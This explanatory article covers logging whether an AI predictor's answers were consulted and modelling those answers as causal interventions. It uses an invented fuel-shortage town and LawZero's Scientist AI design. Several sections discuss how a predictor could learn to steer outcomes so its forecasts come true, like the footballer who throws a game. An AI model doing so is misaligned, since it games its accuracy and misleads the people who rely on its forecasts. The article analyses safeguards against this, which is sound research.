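# Recording and modelling whether an AI system's answer was consulted

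## How a consulted answer enters later training data

Some AI systems answer questions with a probability, such as the probability that a student will finish school or that a town will run short of fuel this week. Developers train such a system on records of past events, and periodically train a successor on a larger set that includes more recent events. If people acted on the older system's answers in the meantime, those answers partly caused some of the recent events. The successor learns from these events too, but ordinary records don't show which ones the answers influenced.

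One proposed remedy is for developers to log whether an answer came before each outcome, and to represent the answer in the system's model of the world as a cause whose value someone sets from outside. This might let training separate what would have happened anyway from the system's influence, or it might only teach the system more precisely how it influences outcomes.

### From question to training record

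Suppose that residents of the town can ask such a system whether fuel will run short this week. The predictor is the trained model that assigns the probability. The scaffold is the ordinary code around it that determines what, if anything, is sent to the residents. The deployed answer is what they receive, and it can differ from the predictor's raw number. For example, the scaffold may turn a probability of 0.6 into a warning, or withhold the number and give no answer.

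A consultation happens when a deployed answer reaches someone who can still act on it. A shortage warning does not count if nobody reads it or if it arrives after the pumps have run dry. Residents who get the warning in time fill their tanks early. At the end of the week, a clerk records whether the town had a shortage. Some months later, the developers add that week as a row in the next training set and train a new predictor on that set. The residents then ask the new predictor about the coming week.

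This loop closes because a prediction can affect the outcome it predicts, which researchers call performativity. The effect can make the prediction more or less accurate. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a video platform that predicts a visitor will like a video, displays it prominently, and so makes the click more likely. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, however, drivers switch to that road and fill it. The debate is much older than machine learning. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast invalidates it, and Robert Merton named the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, replied that a forecaster who allows for the public's reaction can in principle still announce a figure that comes true.

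Predictions cause trouble for training data when they affect the outcomes of the individual cases they are about. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes this as outcome performativity: the outcome depends causally on both the features of the case and the prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, takes an example from Kim and Perdomo. Some US school districts predict each student's chance of graduating, and schools spend more on students with low predictions to help them graduate. When the help works, the record shows a low prediction for a student who graduated, and anyone who scores the predictor on that record will count the school's success as a model error. A later model trained on such records, with no mention of the help, can learn to rate similar students as likely to graduate. A school that trusts the new rating may then withdraw the support that made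 them likely to graduate.

Errors can also build up in the other direction. *Actions Have Consequences* cites a result by Adam and colleagues that a model's false positive rate rises when people rely too heavily on its predictions and it is later trained on the cases it made predictions about. The model then flags a larger share of the cases in which the event does not occur.

A forecast about people changes nothing if nobody consults it, and Grunberg and Modigliani already distinguished such private predictions from public ones. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the same cycle of deployment, altered data and retraining, but its claim that predictions are performative whenever they concern people seems too strong. A log of consultations therefore looks like a natural place to start finding out how common the cycle is.

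### The fuel-shortage example

In this invented example, the town has supply trouble, such as a late tanker or a closed depot, in half of all weeks. If the system releases no answer, the probability of a shortage is 0.5 in a trouble week and 0.1 in any other week. Releasing a warning causes hoarding, which adds 0.2 to either probability. Residents consult the system in 80% of trouble weeks and 20% of other weeks, and for simplicity every consultation ends in a warning.

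| | Weeks with supply trouble | Weeks without |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all weeks | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of shortage, no answer released | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance of shortage, warning released | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Share of these weeks with a consultation | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Shortage rate in the untagged record | 0.66 | 0.14 |

The last row follows from the ones above it. In trouble weeks the clerk records shortages at a rate of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66, and in the other weeks at 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14. The average over the year is 0.40.

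If the system had released no answers all year (the unconsulted course), the rate would have been 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30. The gap is 0.10 because a warning adds 0.2 and residents consult the system in half of all weeks (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10).

The 0.40 figure is correct for an official who wants to know how many shortages to expect next year if the service keeps running and residents use it as they do now. Predicting what would happen if the town closed the service requires the 0.30 figure, which the official can't calculate from the untagged record. Suppose a second town has no forecasting service but has worse luck with its suppliers, so fuel runs short in 66% of trouble weeks and 14% of other weeks. Its clerk's file would be statistically the same as the first town's, so neither more data of this kind nor a better predictor could distinguish the two towns.

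The mistake would not become apparent on its own, either. A predictor that fits the untagged record will put the average chance of a shortage at 0.40, and next year, if residents keep their habits, the clerk will again record about 0.40. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the general case, in which a developer repeatedly refits a model to the data produced by deploying the previous version. They give conditions under which this process converges. Roughly, the loss function has to be well behaved and the data must not shift too sharply when the model changes. The process converges to a point they call performatively stable, where the model is the best available fit to the data that its own deployment generates. They liken such points to echo chambers, because the data provide no evidence against the model even though another model might do better once deployed.

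Developers need not discard data that a consulted answer has influenced. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds on how well a model generalises when its predictions alter the sample it learns from, the wider population, or both. In the worst case, the predictions make themselves true in the sample but false in the population, so the sample is misleading. The paper finds a basic trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it, but it also shows that retraining on distorted samples can improve the bounds. How much a developer can learn from the data depends on knowing something about how the distortion arose.

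The obvious next step is to add a consultation tag to each row of the training record, showing whether and when the system was consulted and what it answered. But comparing the town's consulted weeks with the others would overstate the effect of a warning, because residents mostly consult the system when a tanker is late, and a late tanker causes shortages with or without a warning. Consulted weeks would have had more shortages than the rest even if no warning had been delivered. Statisticians call this confounding, where a common cause of consultation and outcome makes their association differ from the effect of the answer.

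An analyst can compare cases with similar supply trouble only if the record includes that trouble. This isn't possible if, for example, residents heard about the tanker from a cousin at the depot and nobody wrote it down. *Actions Have Consequences* points to an existing method that assumes similar cases react alike to the same prediction, and the method requires that there be no hidden confounders of this sort.

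### Where the proposal comes from

The remedy belongs to a design called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as an alternative to AI agents, meaning systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals. A Scientist AI would explain the world from observations, weighing many candidate theories by how well they account for the data, and would answer questions with probabilities. It is meant to avoid a danger summarised in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which is that training a system to imitate people and to optimise for outcomes can make it goal-directed without anyone noticing. LawZero is the Montréal nonprofit that released the formal version of the argument.

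The version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) splits the system into parts. An ingestion step rewrites raw sources so that a direct measurement ("the depot held 4,000 litres on Monday") looks different from a claim ("the mayor said on Monday that the depot was full"). The predictor trains on the rewritten data and approximates the Bayesian posterior, the probability obtained by applying the rules of probability to a set of starting beliefs and the data. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor as a guardrail. It compares the estimated chance of some designated harm if the answer is released with the chance if no answer is, and withholds the answer when the difference is too large.

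The central safety requirement is consequence-invariant training, which means that training never selects a predictor for the effects of its deployed answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the worry with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants above all to predict the result correctly. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. If no training signal depends on an answer's consequences, training cannot directly favour a predictor that behaves like the footballer.

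None of this stops the answers from having effects. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that even a system that only answers questions acts on the world through its users. They offer two protections: training uses a static dataset with no feedback from the outside world, and a user can ask about a hypothetical world in which the answer has no influence, for example because somebody deletes it at once. In the town's case, a user who does this is asking about the unconsulted course.

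The dataset is static only within a single training run. The 2026 paper allows the observed consequences of deployed answers to enter later, "only as ordinary contextualized observations in a future enlarged dataset". If this year's predictor warns the town, this year's shortages play no part in its training, but they may well be in its successor's training data. The design therefore prevents a feedback loop within each run but still allows one across runs. Such a loop would be part of normal use. In the 2025 paper's account of how a Scientist AI would help researchers, people carry out experiments that the system suggested, add the results to the data, and repeat the process.

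### Two views of the remedy

The case for optimism starts with the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, which treats a deployed answer as an intervention, a variable set from outside, so that its value is no evidence about its usual causes. The predictor has to learn, for example, how likely a shortage is if the scaffold releases a warning and how likely it is if the scaffold doesn't. To help with this, the paper suggests staging small cases in which a prediction can affect its own outcome and adding the results to the data. The tag complements this variable, since a row about a shortage can help estimate the effect of warnings only if it also records whether a warning went out.

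On this view, tags and the causal variable together split the town's 0.40 into 0.30 due to other causes and 0.10 due to the warnings. The predictor models the influence of its answers as one more mechanism, like late tankers, and modelling that influence does not give it a goal of using it. The guardrail depends on this modelling, because a scaffold can compare releasing an answer with withholding it only if the predictor can estimate the effect of both.

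Sceptics look at the same rows and see a training set for influence. Each one pairs an answer with what came of it, which is just the material from which to learn which answers move which outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show why that knowledge could be put to use. Let φ be the model now in place, θ its replacement, and D(·) the data that result from deploying either one. The error of the replacement after release is then

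Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term falls when the new model fits present conditions better, which is learning. The bracketed term falls when deploying the new model shifts the world towards data on which its error is smaller, which they call steering. For example, a warning that raises the probability of a shortage from 0.5 to 0.7 makes that week's outcome easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues accept that choosing among versions of a predictor by their error after deployment would create pressure to steer the world, and they respond by forbidding such selection. The sceptic objects that a tag doesn't enforce this ban and makes any breach of it more effective.

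These views conflict less than they seem to. To get from 0.40 back to 0.30, a model needs an estimate of the 0.2 that a warning adds, so a model that succeeds also has an estimate of its own influence. The views can still differ on whether the 0.2 can be estimated from the town's logs, given that residents consult mainly in bad weeks, and on whether anything in training or in the scaffold exploits that estimate. Knowing the 0.2 gives a predictor no direct advantage in selection if the developers never score it on the weeks that followed its own warnings, but it does if they keep whichever version had the best record last year, even if they tagged the data carefully.

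## What a consultation record must contain

An analyst can recover the 0.2 that a warning adds only if the town recorded enough at the time. A yes-or-no column headed "consulted" is not enough. The table shows a fuller record for one week in the invented town, and what an analyst loses if a field is empty.

| Field | Entry for one week | What an analyst can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Will fuel run short by Sunday?" | Which outcome the answer was about |
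| Information available at the time | Late tanker; 4,000 litres at the depot | Whether warned and unwarned weeks were alike to begin with |
| Exact answer or refusal | "60% chance of a shortage" | How outcomes vary with what residents heard |
| Model version | Version 3, with data up to June | Whether a change in outcomes followed a change of model |
| Recipients | 1,000 subscribers | Whose behaviour the answer could have changed |
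| Times of release and outcome | Monday 09:00; pumps dry on Thursday | Whether the answer came early enough to matter |
| Probability of release | 0.9 | How to correct for more frequent warnings in bad weeks |
| How the clerk established the outcome | Visit to both filling stations | Whether warned weeks merely got a closer look |

Several of these fields are easy to fill in wrongly. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, who built Microsoft's Decision Service, describe how this happens in commercial software in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016). The service uses a contextual bandit, a kind of learning in which the software looks at the circumstances, picks one of several actions (such as which article to put at the top of a news page) and learns only from the result of that action. The team had seen systems that stored the circumstances as a reference to a database that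 another process kept updating. The values in the training data then differed from those the software had used when it chose.

A town record that pointed to the depot's current stock level would have the same fault. By Friday the stock is low partly because the warning sent residents to the pumps. An analyst who compares only weeks with equal stock therefore holds part of the warning's effect fixed, and will probably underestimate the whole effect.

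The exact answer matters because real systems release many different numbers, unlike the town's system with its single warning. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) uses a simple model in which the outcome is the sum of a part that depends on the case and α times the prediction. Suppose developers fit a predictor to these outcomes without recording the old model's predictions, and then deploy a new model. The fitted predictor's error in each case will be α times the difference between the new model's prediction and the old one's. If α is 0.2 and a student's prediction changes from 0.3 to 0.8, the error is 0.1, and more records of the same kind won't reduce it. Earlier work on evaluating decision policies had stressed logging the probability of each choice. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues argue that developers also need the prediction,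 although even that is not always sufficient.

A wrong timestamp can hide an effect entirely. Bengio and colleagues let a Scientist AI consider only causal models in which no cause has a later timestamp than its effect. If the ingestion step dates Monday's warning by when it downloaded the log, and the download came after Thursday's shortage, no permitted model can treat the warning as a cause of the shortage. The record must also identify the exact model version. The notation in Bengio and colleagues' paper labels each deployed answer with the dataset behind it, but training also involves random choices, so two predictors trained on the same data can answer differently.

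The probability of release has to describe the event the log records. Editors at MSN, Microsoft's news site, sometimes override the software's choice by locking a story in place. Agarwal and colleagues report that typical systems then log the editors' choice with the probability of the software's choice, so the logged probability is wrong. The same error would occur in the town if a duty officer blocked a warning and the log paired "no answer" with the scaffold's 0.9 probability of sending an answer. The log should contain both what the scaffold chose and what was sent.

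### Asked, released, read, believed, acted on

A yes/no tag also does not show which event it refers to. A resident may ask without getting an answer, or the scaffold may release a warning that nobody reads. Residents may read a warning but not believe it, or believe it but not act on it.

Take 100 weeks with supply trouble in which somebody asked about fuel. The chance of a shortage is 0.9 if residents hoard because of a warning and 0.5 otherwise. The scaffold released a warning in 80 of these weeks. Residents read it in 60, believed it in 40 and acted on it in 30. Suppose for now that each step fails in random weeks.

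| "Consulted" means | Weeks with this event | Shortage rate in those weeks | Excess over 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody asked | 100 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| The scaffold released a warning | 80 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Residents read it | 60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Residents believed it | 40 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Residents acted on it | 30 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Every row describes the same 12 extra shortages, spread over a different number of weeks. A developer deciding whether to release warnings needs the 0.15 figure, which already allows for warnings that nobody reads. The 0.20 from the earlier example is the effect of consultation, which here means that a warning reaches people. If the tag means "read", the 20 weeks with an unread warning count as unconsulted, and anyone who takes the tag to mean "released" will misjudge the effect of releasing a warning.

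In practice, residents are more likely to believe a warning when they can already see a queue at the pumps, and a queue is itself a sign that fuel is running out. This confounding tends to get worse towards the bottom of the table, where more depends on what people know and how they react. Release is the only event that the scaffold controls, so it is the only one that developers can randomise. It seems sensible to treat release as the basic event and to keep the others in separate fields.

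Some of those fields will be unreliable. Software can log a question, a release and perhaps an opened message. Belief is harder to record. Bengio and colleagues count people's beliefs among the things that cannot be observed directly in any dataset and that a model can at best estimate. If a resident ticks a box marked "I believed the warning", the log records what the resident said, which may differ from what they believed.

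The record also needs a field for refusals. A resident who sees "no answer available" may guess that the guardrail predicted something bad, and fill the tank anyway. The 2026 paper uses one symbol for any question for which the scaffold deployed no prediction. That symbol alone doesn't distinguish a refusal that a resident saw from a question that nobody asked.

### Storing the system's own old answers

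If the successor's training set includes last year's warnings, the worst way to store one would be as the sentence "fuel will run short this week", in the same format as a reading from the depot's gauge. The successor would learn its predecessor's predictions as facts.

The designers of Scientist AI intend the ingestion step to prevent this through what they call contextualization. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain in *The Scientist AI* that even when a statement is false, it is true that a particular source made it at a particular time. They imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. A model trained on the raw text would come to repeat the claim, whereas a model trained on contextualized text would mainly learn more about the people who make it.

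For the town, the stored entry would be something like "Subscribers received Version 3's forecast of a 60% chance of a shortage on Monday at 09:00". The next predictor can use it to learn how reliable Version 3 was, just as it can learn how reliable the mayor is. The entry provides little new evidence about the fuel supply, because Version 3 computed its forecast from data that the next predictor also has. The entry does add the information that people in the town received the forecast.

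Bengio and colleagues call this kind of record a communication act, and it includes the source, venue and time. Their worked example is a Flat Earth Society web page, so the entry above extends their rule to a new kind of source. Their definition does not quite fit that source, because a communication act is something a named agent uttered and the predictor is designed not to be an agent. They also allow the factual format for the output of an executed computation, and a forecast is such an output. An ingestion step could properly store "Version 3 returned 0.6 for this question" as a fact about a program, but it would be a mistake to store "the chance of a shortage is 0.6" as a fact about the town.

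It is unknown how well software could apply this distinction to millions of records. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualization but give no finished algorithm. They expect occasional errors, and recommend checking data quality and giving more cautious answers where the data are doubtful.

Contextualization also doesn't link answers to their outcomes. "Version 3 issued a warning on Monday" and "the pumps ran dry on Thursday" can both be correct records but sit in different files with nothing to connect them. The predictor can't connect them from memory because it is designed to retain nothing between queries, so the software around it has to write the log and match answers to outcomes.

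### Existing logs and standards

The Decision Service does this matching with an event key. When the software chooses an action, it immediately logs the key with the circumstances, the action and the probability of choosing it. The result arrives later under the same key, and a separate component joins the two. The service also logs which version of its decision rule it used and derives its random choices from the key, so that developers can replay any decision exactly. Agarwal and colleagues report that it ran on the MSN homepage for tens of millions of users, at thousands of requests per second. Data volume is therefore unlikely to prevent anyone from keeping consultation records.

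Matching an answer to its outcome is harder for a forecaster than it was for MSN. MSN waited ten minutes for a reader to click, and the click came from the page that displayed the article. A shortage may occur days after a warning, and the clerk who records it has probably never seen the event key.

General standards for provenance, or where a piece of data came from, cover a different part of the record. PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, is a vocabulary for describing things, the activities that produced them, and the people or software responsible. A developer could use it to link a warning to the model run that produced it, and that run to the model's training data. PROV has no field for the probability of release, so a developer who wants to record it has to add one.

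Logs of what people do with an answer are less settled. If a hospital's software makes a doctor dismiss an alert before continuing, the hospital can log that the alert was on the doctor's screen, but not whether the doctor believed it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that current logs mostly record system events such as inputs, outputs and model versions. It proposes also recording when a person checked the output and who made the final decision, which would help establish whether an answer was "read" or "acted on". The paper illustrates its scheme with an invented hiring process and a court case about an Air Canada chatbot. These examples make the scheme plausible but don't show that busy staff would fill in the fields accurately.

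### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act will require some of this logging for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, such systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It does not require a record of the later outcome or the probability of release, so a company could comply and still be unable to estimate what effect its system's answers had.

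Article 15(4) addresses feedback loops. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read it as applying to systems that learn online, which keep updating as new data arrive. Developers of these systems must "duly address" the loops and eliminate or reduce the risks. They think developers of systems trained once on a fixed dataset must also deal with feedback loops, because a loop can damage accuracy, which Article 15(1) covers. A predictor that developers replace each year with one trained on a larger dataset falls somewhere between these cases.

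Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's 2026 amendment to the Act postponed both until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in areas such as education and employment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For models of a system already on the market by the relevant date, the duties don't apply until the design changes significantly. The amendment's recitals don't specify whether retraining on newer data would count as such a change.

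### Privacy, deletion and missing outcomes

The list of recipients is likely to be the most sensitive field. Anyone who reads in a log that a named person asked about bankruptcy or a diagnosis learns something about that person, even before any outcome is known. Developers can reduce the risk by replacing names with random identifiers, then destroying the table that links identifiers to names once they have matched answers to outcomes.

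For slow outcomes, that table must be kept for a long time. A school that predicts a fourteen-year-old's chance of graduating waits about four years to find out. Keeping the data that long can conflict with privacy rules. The amended Act lets developers use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary, and identifies systems whose outputs influence their later inputs as a special concern. But developers must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. If they delete it before the student's final year, nobody can match the prediction to the result.

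Some outcomes never arrive. The Decision Service waits for a fixed time and then enters a default value, such as zero for "no click". The fixed wait keeps the system from favouring actions that get quick responses, as it would if it learned from each result on arrival. The default is reasonable on a web page, where silence usually means that nobody clicked, but it could badly mislead the town. Suppose warnings had no effect and shortages occurred in half of all weeks. If the clerk checks the pumps in every warned week but in only 80% of the others, and enters "no shortage" for the unchecked weeks, the file will show a shortage rate of 0.5 with warnings and 0.4 without. The apparent effect of 0.1 comes entirely from the clerk checking less often in weeks without warnings. Entering "unknown" for those unchecked weeks and noting how the clerk established each outcome would at least make the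 problem visible.

Answers that are passed on outside the logged channel are harder to deal with. A subscriber who reads Monday's warning aloud at work informs a dozen people who aren't listed as recipients. Some of them may live in the next town, whose clerk will record no consultation that week.

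## The answer as an intervention in the world model

A log can show that a warning went out on Monday and that the pumps ran dry on Thursday, but not whether the pumps would have run dry without the warning. To estimate that, a predictor needs a causal model, a description of which events cause which others.

### The causal graph

Researchers usually draw a causal model as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In the invented town, the main chain is:

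supply trouble → residents ask → warning released → hoarding → shortage

A second arrow runs directly from supply trouble to shortage, because a late tanker can empty the pumps even if nobody hoards. In this town, every question leads to a warning that residents read in time, so asking, release and consultation all happen in the same weeks. Asking and release still need separate nodes in the graph, because somebody could change one without the other. For example, an official could release a warning that nobody asked for.

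A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable that calculates its value from its direct causes and independent random noise.

| Variable | Direct causes | How its value comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Supply trouble | None in the model | Occurs in half of all weeks |
| Residents ask | Supply trouble | Chance of 0.8 with trouble, 0.2 without |
| Warning released | Residents ask | Always follows a question, and never occurs otherwise |
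| Hoarding | Warning released | Chance of 0.5 after a warning, 0 otherwise |
| Shortage | Supply trouble, hoarding | Chance of 0.5 with trouble, 0.1 without; hoarding adds 0.4 |

A warning leads to hoarding half the time, and hoarding adds 0.4, so on average a warning adds 0.2, as before. A real system's graph would also need an arrow from the depot's data to the warning, because the predictor uses that data.

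An intervention, written do(...), replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Under do(warning released), the warning goes out whether or not anybody asks. It can still cause hoarding, which can cause a shortage. But the warning no longer depends on anything earlier in the chain, so it carries no information about the tanker.

### Conditioning and intervening

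Suppose an analyst reads the log for 100 typical weeks. Fifty had supply trouble, and residents consulted the system in 40 of those. They also consulted it in 10 of the 50 weeks without trouble. Trouble therefore occurred in 40 of the 50 weeks when residents consulted the system, so learning that they consulted it raises the probability of trouble from 0.5 to 0.8. This is conditioning, in which the analyst keeps only the weeks that match the observation.

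Now suppose an official tosses a coin every Monday. On heads, she sends everyone a warning, and on tails, she keeps the system silent no matter who asks. The coin doesn't depend on the tanker, so the probability of trouble in a warned week stays at 0.5.

| | Consultation observed in the log | Consultation set by the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of supply trouble, given a consultation | 0.80 | 0.50 |
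| Chance of shortage with a consultation | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Chance of shortage without one | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Difference between the two | 0.44 | 0.20 |

Only 0.20 of the 0.44 is the effect of the warning. The other 0.24 arises because trouble is more common in consulted weeks (0.8 against 0.2) and adds 0.4 to the chance of a shortage. The discrepancy disappears if the analyst knows which weeks had trouble and compares consulted with unconsulted weeks separately for weeks with and without trouble. We could easily calculate the right-hand column because we knew the equations, but recovering it from a log alone requires further conditions.

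A model can make the same mistake about its own output. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one of which contains a prize. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model then has to choose without that knowledge, so it picks a box at random. If it treats this choice as the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to finding the prize. Treating the choice as an intervention gives the correct probability, 1/2. The paper also simulates a game with five levers, one of which pays out more often than the rest. When the model conditioned on its own earlier choices, it tended to repeat them, and two of the three runs shown settled on a wrong lever. When it treated them as interventions, all three runs ended up mostly on the best lever.

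In the town, the predictor would make the equivalent mistake if it raised its probability of a late tanker because the scaffold had just sent a warning.

The residents' question, however, is evidence of supply trouble, because people ask more often when a tanker is late, whatever the scaffold does next. The predictor should therefore condition on the question and intervene on the answer. Once residents have asked, the probability of supply trouble is 0.8, and the chance of a shortage is 0.62 if the scaffold sends a warning and 0.42 if it doesn't. A yes/no consultation tag doesn't separate the question from the answer.

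### Statements about the system's own answers

The world model in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues consists of statements that are either true or false, such as "the town ran short of fuel in the week of 5 October". Users can combine statements with "and" and "not" to form questions.

To treat an answer as an intervention, the model needs a variable for it, so some statements must be about answers. This could become circular, because an answer is an event that people can ask about, and so is the answer to their question. Bengio and colleagues avoid the circularity by building the language in levels. The lowest level contains ordinary statements. The next adds statements about the system's answers to questions at the lowest level, such as "the system gave 60% when asked whether fuel would run short". Each further level adds statements about the system's answers to questions at the level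 below it. Every statement belongs to some finite level, so no answer is defined in terms of itself.

The model stores each answer as a binary number, with one statement per digit. For example, 0.625 is 0.101 in binary, so storing it to three binary digits takes three statements. One further digit records whether the system gave an answer at all, which is how the model represents "no prediction". Withholding an answer and releasing one are therefore two settings of the same variable, which lets the predictor compare their effects. Only the scaffold can choose "no prediction", because the predictor always produces a number.

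The comparison assumes that withholding is the cautious option and has little effect. Bengio and colleagues note that cases where withholding is itself risky need separate analysis. The town is such a case if residents take a refusal as a bad sign. Setting the answer to "no prediction" will then not show how events would go if nobody consulted the answer.

The predictor is not given the correct causal graph, so its answer should be a weighted average over all possible causal models. In this design, a causal model is a program that returns the direct causes and the equation for any variable. Shorter programs start with more weight, and weight then shifts towards those that best explain the data. If the predictor splits its weight equally between a model in which warnings add 0.2 and one in which they add nothing, it will predict an effect of 0.1.

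The weights matter because the result of an intervention depends on which way the causal arrows point. As Ortega and colleagues note, if opening a box put the prize inside it, a model that opened a box at random would be right to predict that the prize was there.

The formal language contains statements about answers but not do(...) expressions. Bengio and colleagues sketch a way to add these expressions but leave the details to later work. They also don't define a variable for consultation, but developers could add one as an ordinary statement, such as "residents asked about fuel at 08:50 on Monday", if the log contains that information.

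### Which beliefs an answer may change

Under Requirement 3.28 of the paper, developers must train the predictor for these comparisons by teaching it to answer interventional queries correctly, such as how likely a shortage is if the scaffold releases a forecast of 60%. They must also prevent learning signals from passing back through the deployed answer into the predictor, which affects what training rewards.

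Remark 3.29, which follows it, states the rule that setting an answer in such queries should change the predictor's probabilities for "future" variables but not for "past" ones.

The past variables are the statements in the training data, anything that could have caused them, and the causal models themselves. All other variables count as future, whatever their dates. Suppose the training data end in June and the scaffold sends a warning in October. Under the rule, the predictor can't treat this warning as evidence that more tankers were late last winter, or that residents react more strongly to warnings than it had estimated. This prevents some versions of the two-box mistake.

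The rule as worded doesn't block all of these mistakes. A tanker that is late in October can't have caused anything in a dataset that ends in June, so it counts as a future variable, even if the delay came before the warning. If the official sends a warning that nobody asked for, and the predictor raises its probability of supply trouble that week from 0.5 to 0.8, the predictor has made the mistake in the table above without breaking the rule. The word "correctly" in the requirement has to rule this out, because in a correct causal model no arrow runs from the warning to the tanker, so setting the warning can't change the probability that the tanker is late. The design's rule about timestamps also helps, if the timestamps are accurate.

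Remark 3.29 also suggests turning small pieces of causal models into training exercises that use the do(...) notation. These exercises can teach the predictor what an intervention is, but not how real residents behave.

For that, Bengio and colleagues suggest the staged cases mentioned earlier. In an invented example, developers tell volunteers what share of them will walk through the left-hand door, then count how many do. If the developers choose the figure at random, announcing it is a real intervention, and the count shows its effect.

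It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a town. The design assumes that every future variable follows the same equation as some past variable, much as the laws of physics stay the same from year to year. If the training data contain no real warnings, the staged cases may be the only past examples of people reacting to the system's answers. But volunteers choosing a door aren't worried about running out of fuel, so the equation that describes them could be wrong for the town. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the suggestion.

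The number of combinations to learn is another difficulty. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating an event and its intervened version as two different symbols. Three yes-or-no events have 2³ = 8 possible histories, but if each could also have been set from outside, each has four possible values and there are 4³ = 64 histories. A predictor that covers every possible question has far more histories to learn, so it will have to generalise from a small share of them.

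In 2021 Ortega and colleagues described a closely related task as an open problem: training a model to act well using only recordings of an expert whose choices may have had hidden causes. More recordings don't solve the problem, because the hidden causes affect all of them. Fornasiere and colleagues, who describe the design for general readers, would ask the predictor during training how likely an event would be if the predictor answered q, for various values of q, regardless of what it would actually answer. They say getting accurate answers to such questions is still an open problem.

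### Three queries

Once the deployed answer is a variable, a user or developer can ask for three different probabilities of the same shortage.

| Query | Intervention | Average week | Week in which residents have asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is a shortage if the scaffold releases no answer? | do(answer = no prediction) | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| How likely is it if the scaffold releases a warning? | do(answer = warning) | 0.50 | 0.62 |
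| How likely is it if the scaffold follows its usual policy? | do(all answers = usual policy) | 0.40 | 0.62 |

The last two figures in the right-hand column are equal because this town's scaffold always sends a warning when residents ask. If it withheld half of its warnings at random, the policy figure would be 0.52.

"No answer" can mean no answer to this question or no answers at all. To decide whether to release a forecast, the guardrail compares releasing it with withholding only that answer while the system keeps answering other questions. Even if the forecast is withheld, residents might still hoard because the system advised somebody to buy a jerrycan. To measure the risk from the system as a whole, Bengio and colleagues compare its guarded policy with a policy of never answering. An official deciding whether to close the service needs this second comparison.

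The question "Will fuel run short by Sunday?" doesn't specify which of the three probabilities the user wants. Someone who asks privately in order to make a decision normally wants the first. Suppose a baker asks whether her business will run out of cash by March. If the system replies "5%" because it expects her to cut costs when she hears the forecast, she can't tell whether she needs to cut them. She wants to know what will happen if she carries on as she is, and perhaps also under each plan she is considering.

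A subscriber who receives a fuel warning along with 999 other people can't stop the others from reacting. So to find out whether there will be fuel on Friday, she needs the second probability, which is calculated for the answer that everyone actually receives. The third probability suits the official mentioned earlier, who wants to know how many shortages to expect next year.

The paper's default is not entirely clear. In one definition, the scaffold looks for a number that will still be right after people have heard it, which is a version of the second query. But the definition of the guarded system starts from the predictor's plain estimate, with no intervention on the answer. That estimate depends on what the predictor expects the scaffold to release, so it is closest to the third query. Neither query would suit the baker, so a scaffold for private users would have to request the no-answer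 figure explicitly and label it, for example as "40% if you change nothing".

Releasing this figure is still an intervention, so the guardrail needs to check its effects. The baker may well cut her costs after reading it, and then her risk is no longer 40%. Anyone who later scores the forecast against what happened to her business would be comparing a risk estimated as if she had not read the figure with an outcome that reading it may have changed.

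### Old answers in a new dataset

When Version 3 of the town's system sent a warning, its world model represented that warning as an intervention. A year later, the warning is a row in the data that developers use to train Version 4. It isn't obvious whether Version 4 should treat it as an intervention or as an ordinary observation.

Ortega and colleagues hold that a model's past actions must count as interventions. Otherwise, they argue, a language model that generates a lot of text and then learns from it will only confirm its own biases.

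Applying this rule to the whole consultation, however, would give Version 4 a wrong estimate of the warnings' effect. Suppose the log for the warned weeks is missing the depot's readings and contains only the tag "consulted". If Version 4 treats the tag as set from outside, it will estimate that half of those weeks had supply trouble, and so predict a shortage rate of 0.30 without warnings. The logged rate is 0.62, so Version 4 would attribute the difference of 0.32 to the warnings, when their real effect is 0.20.

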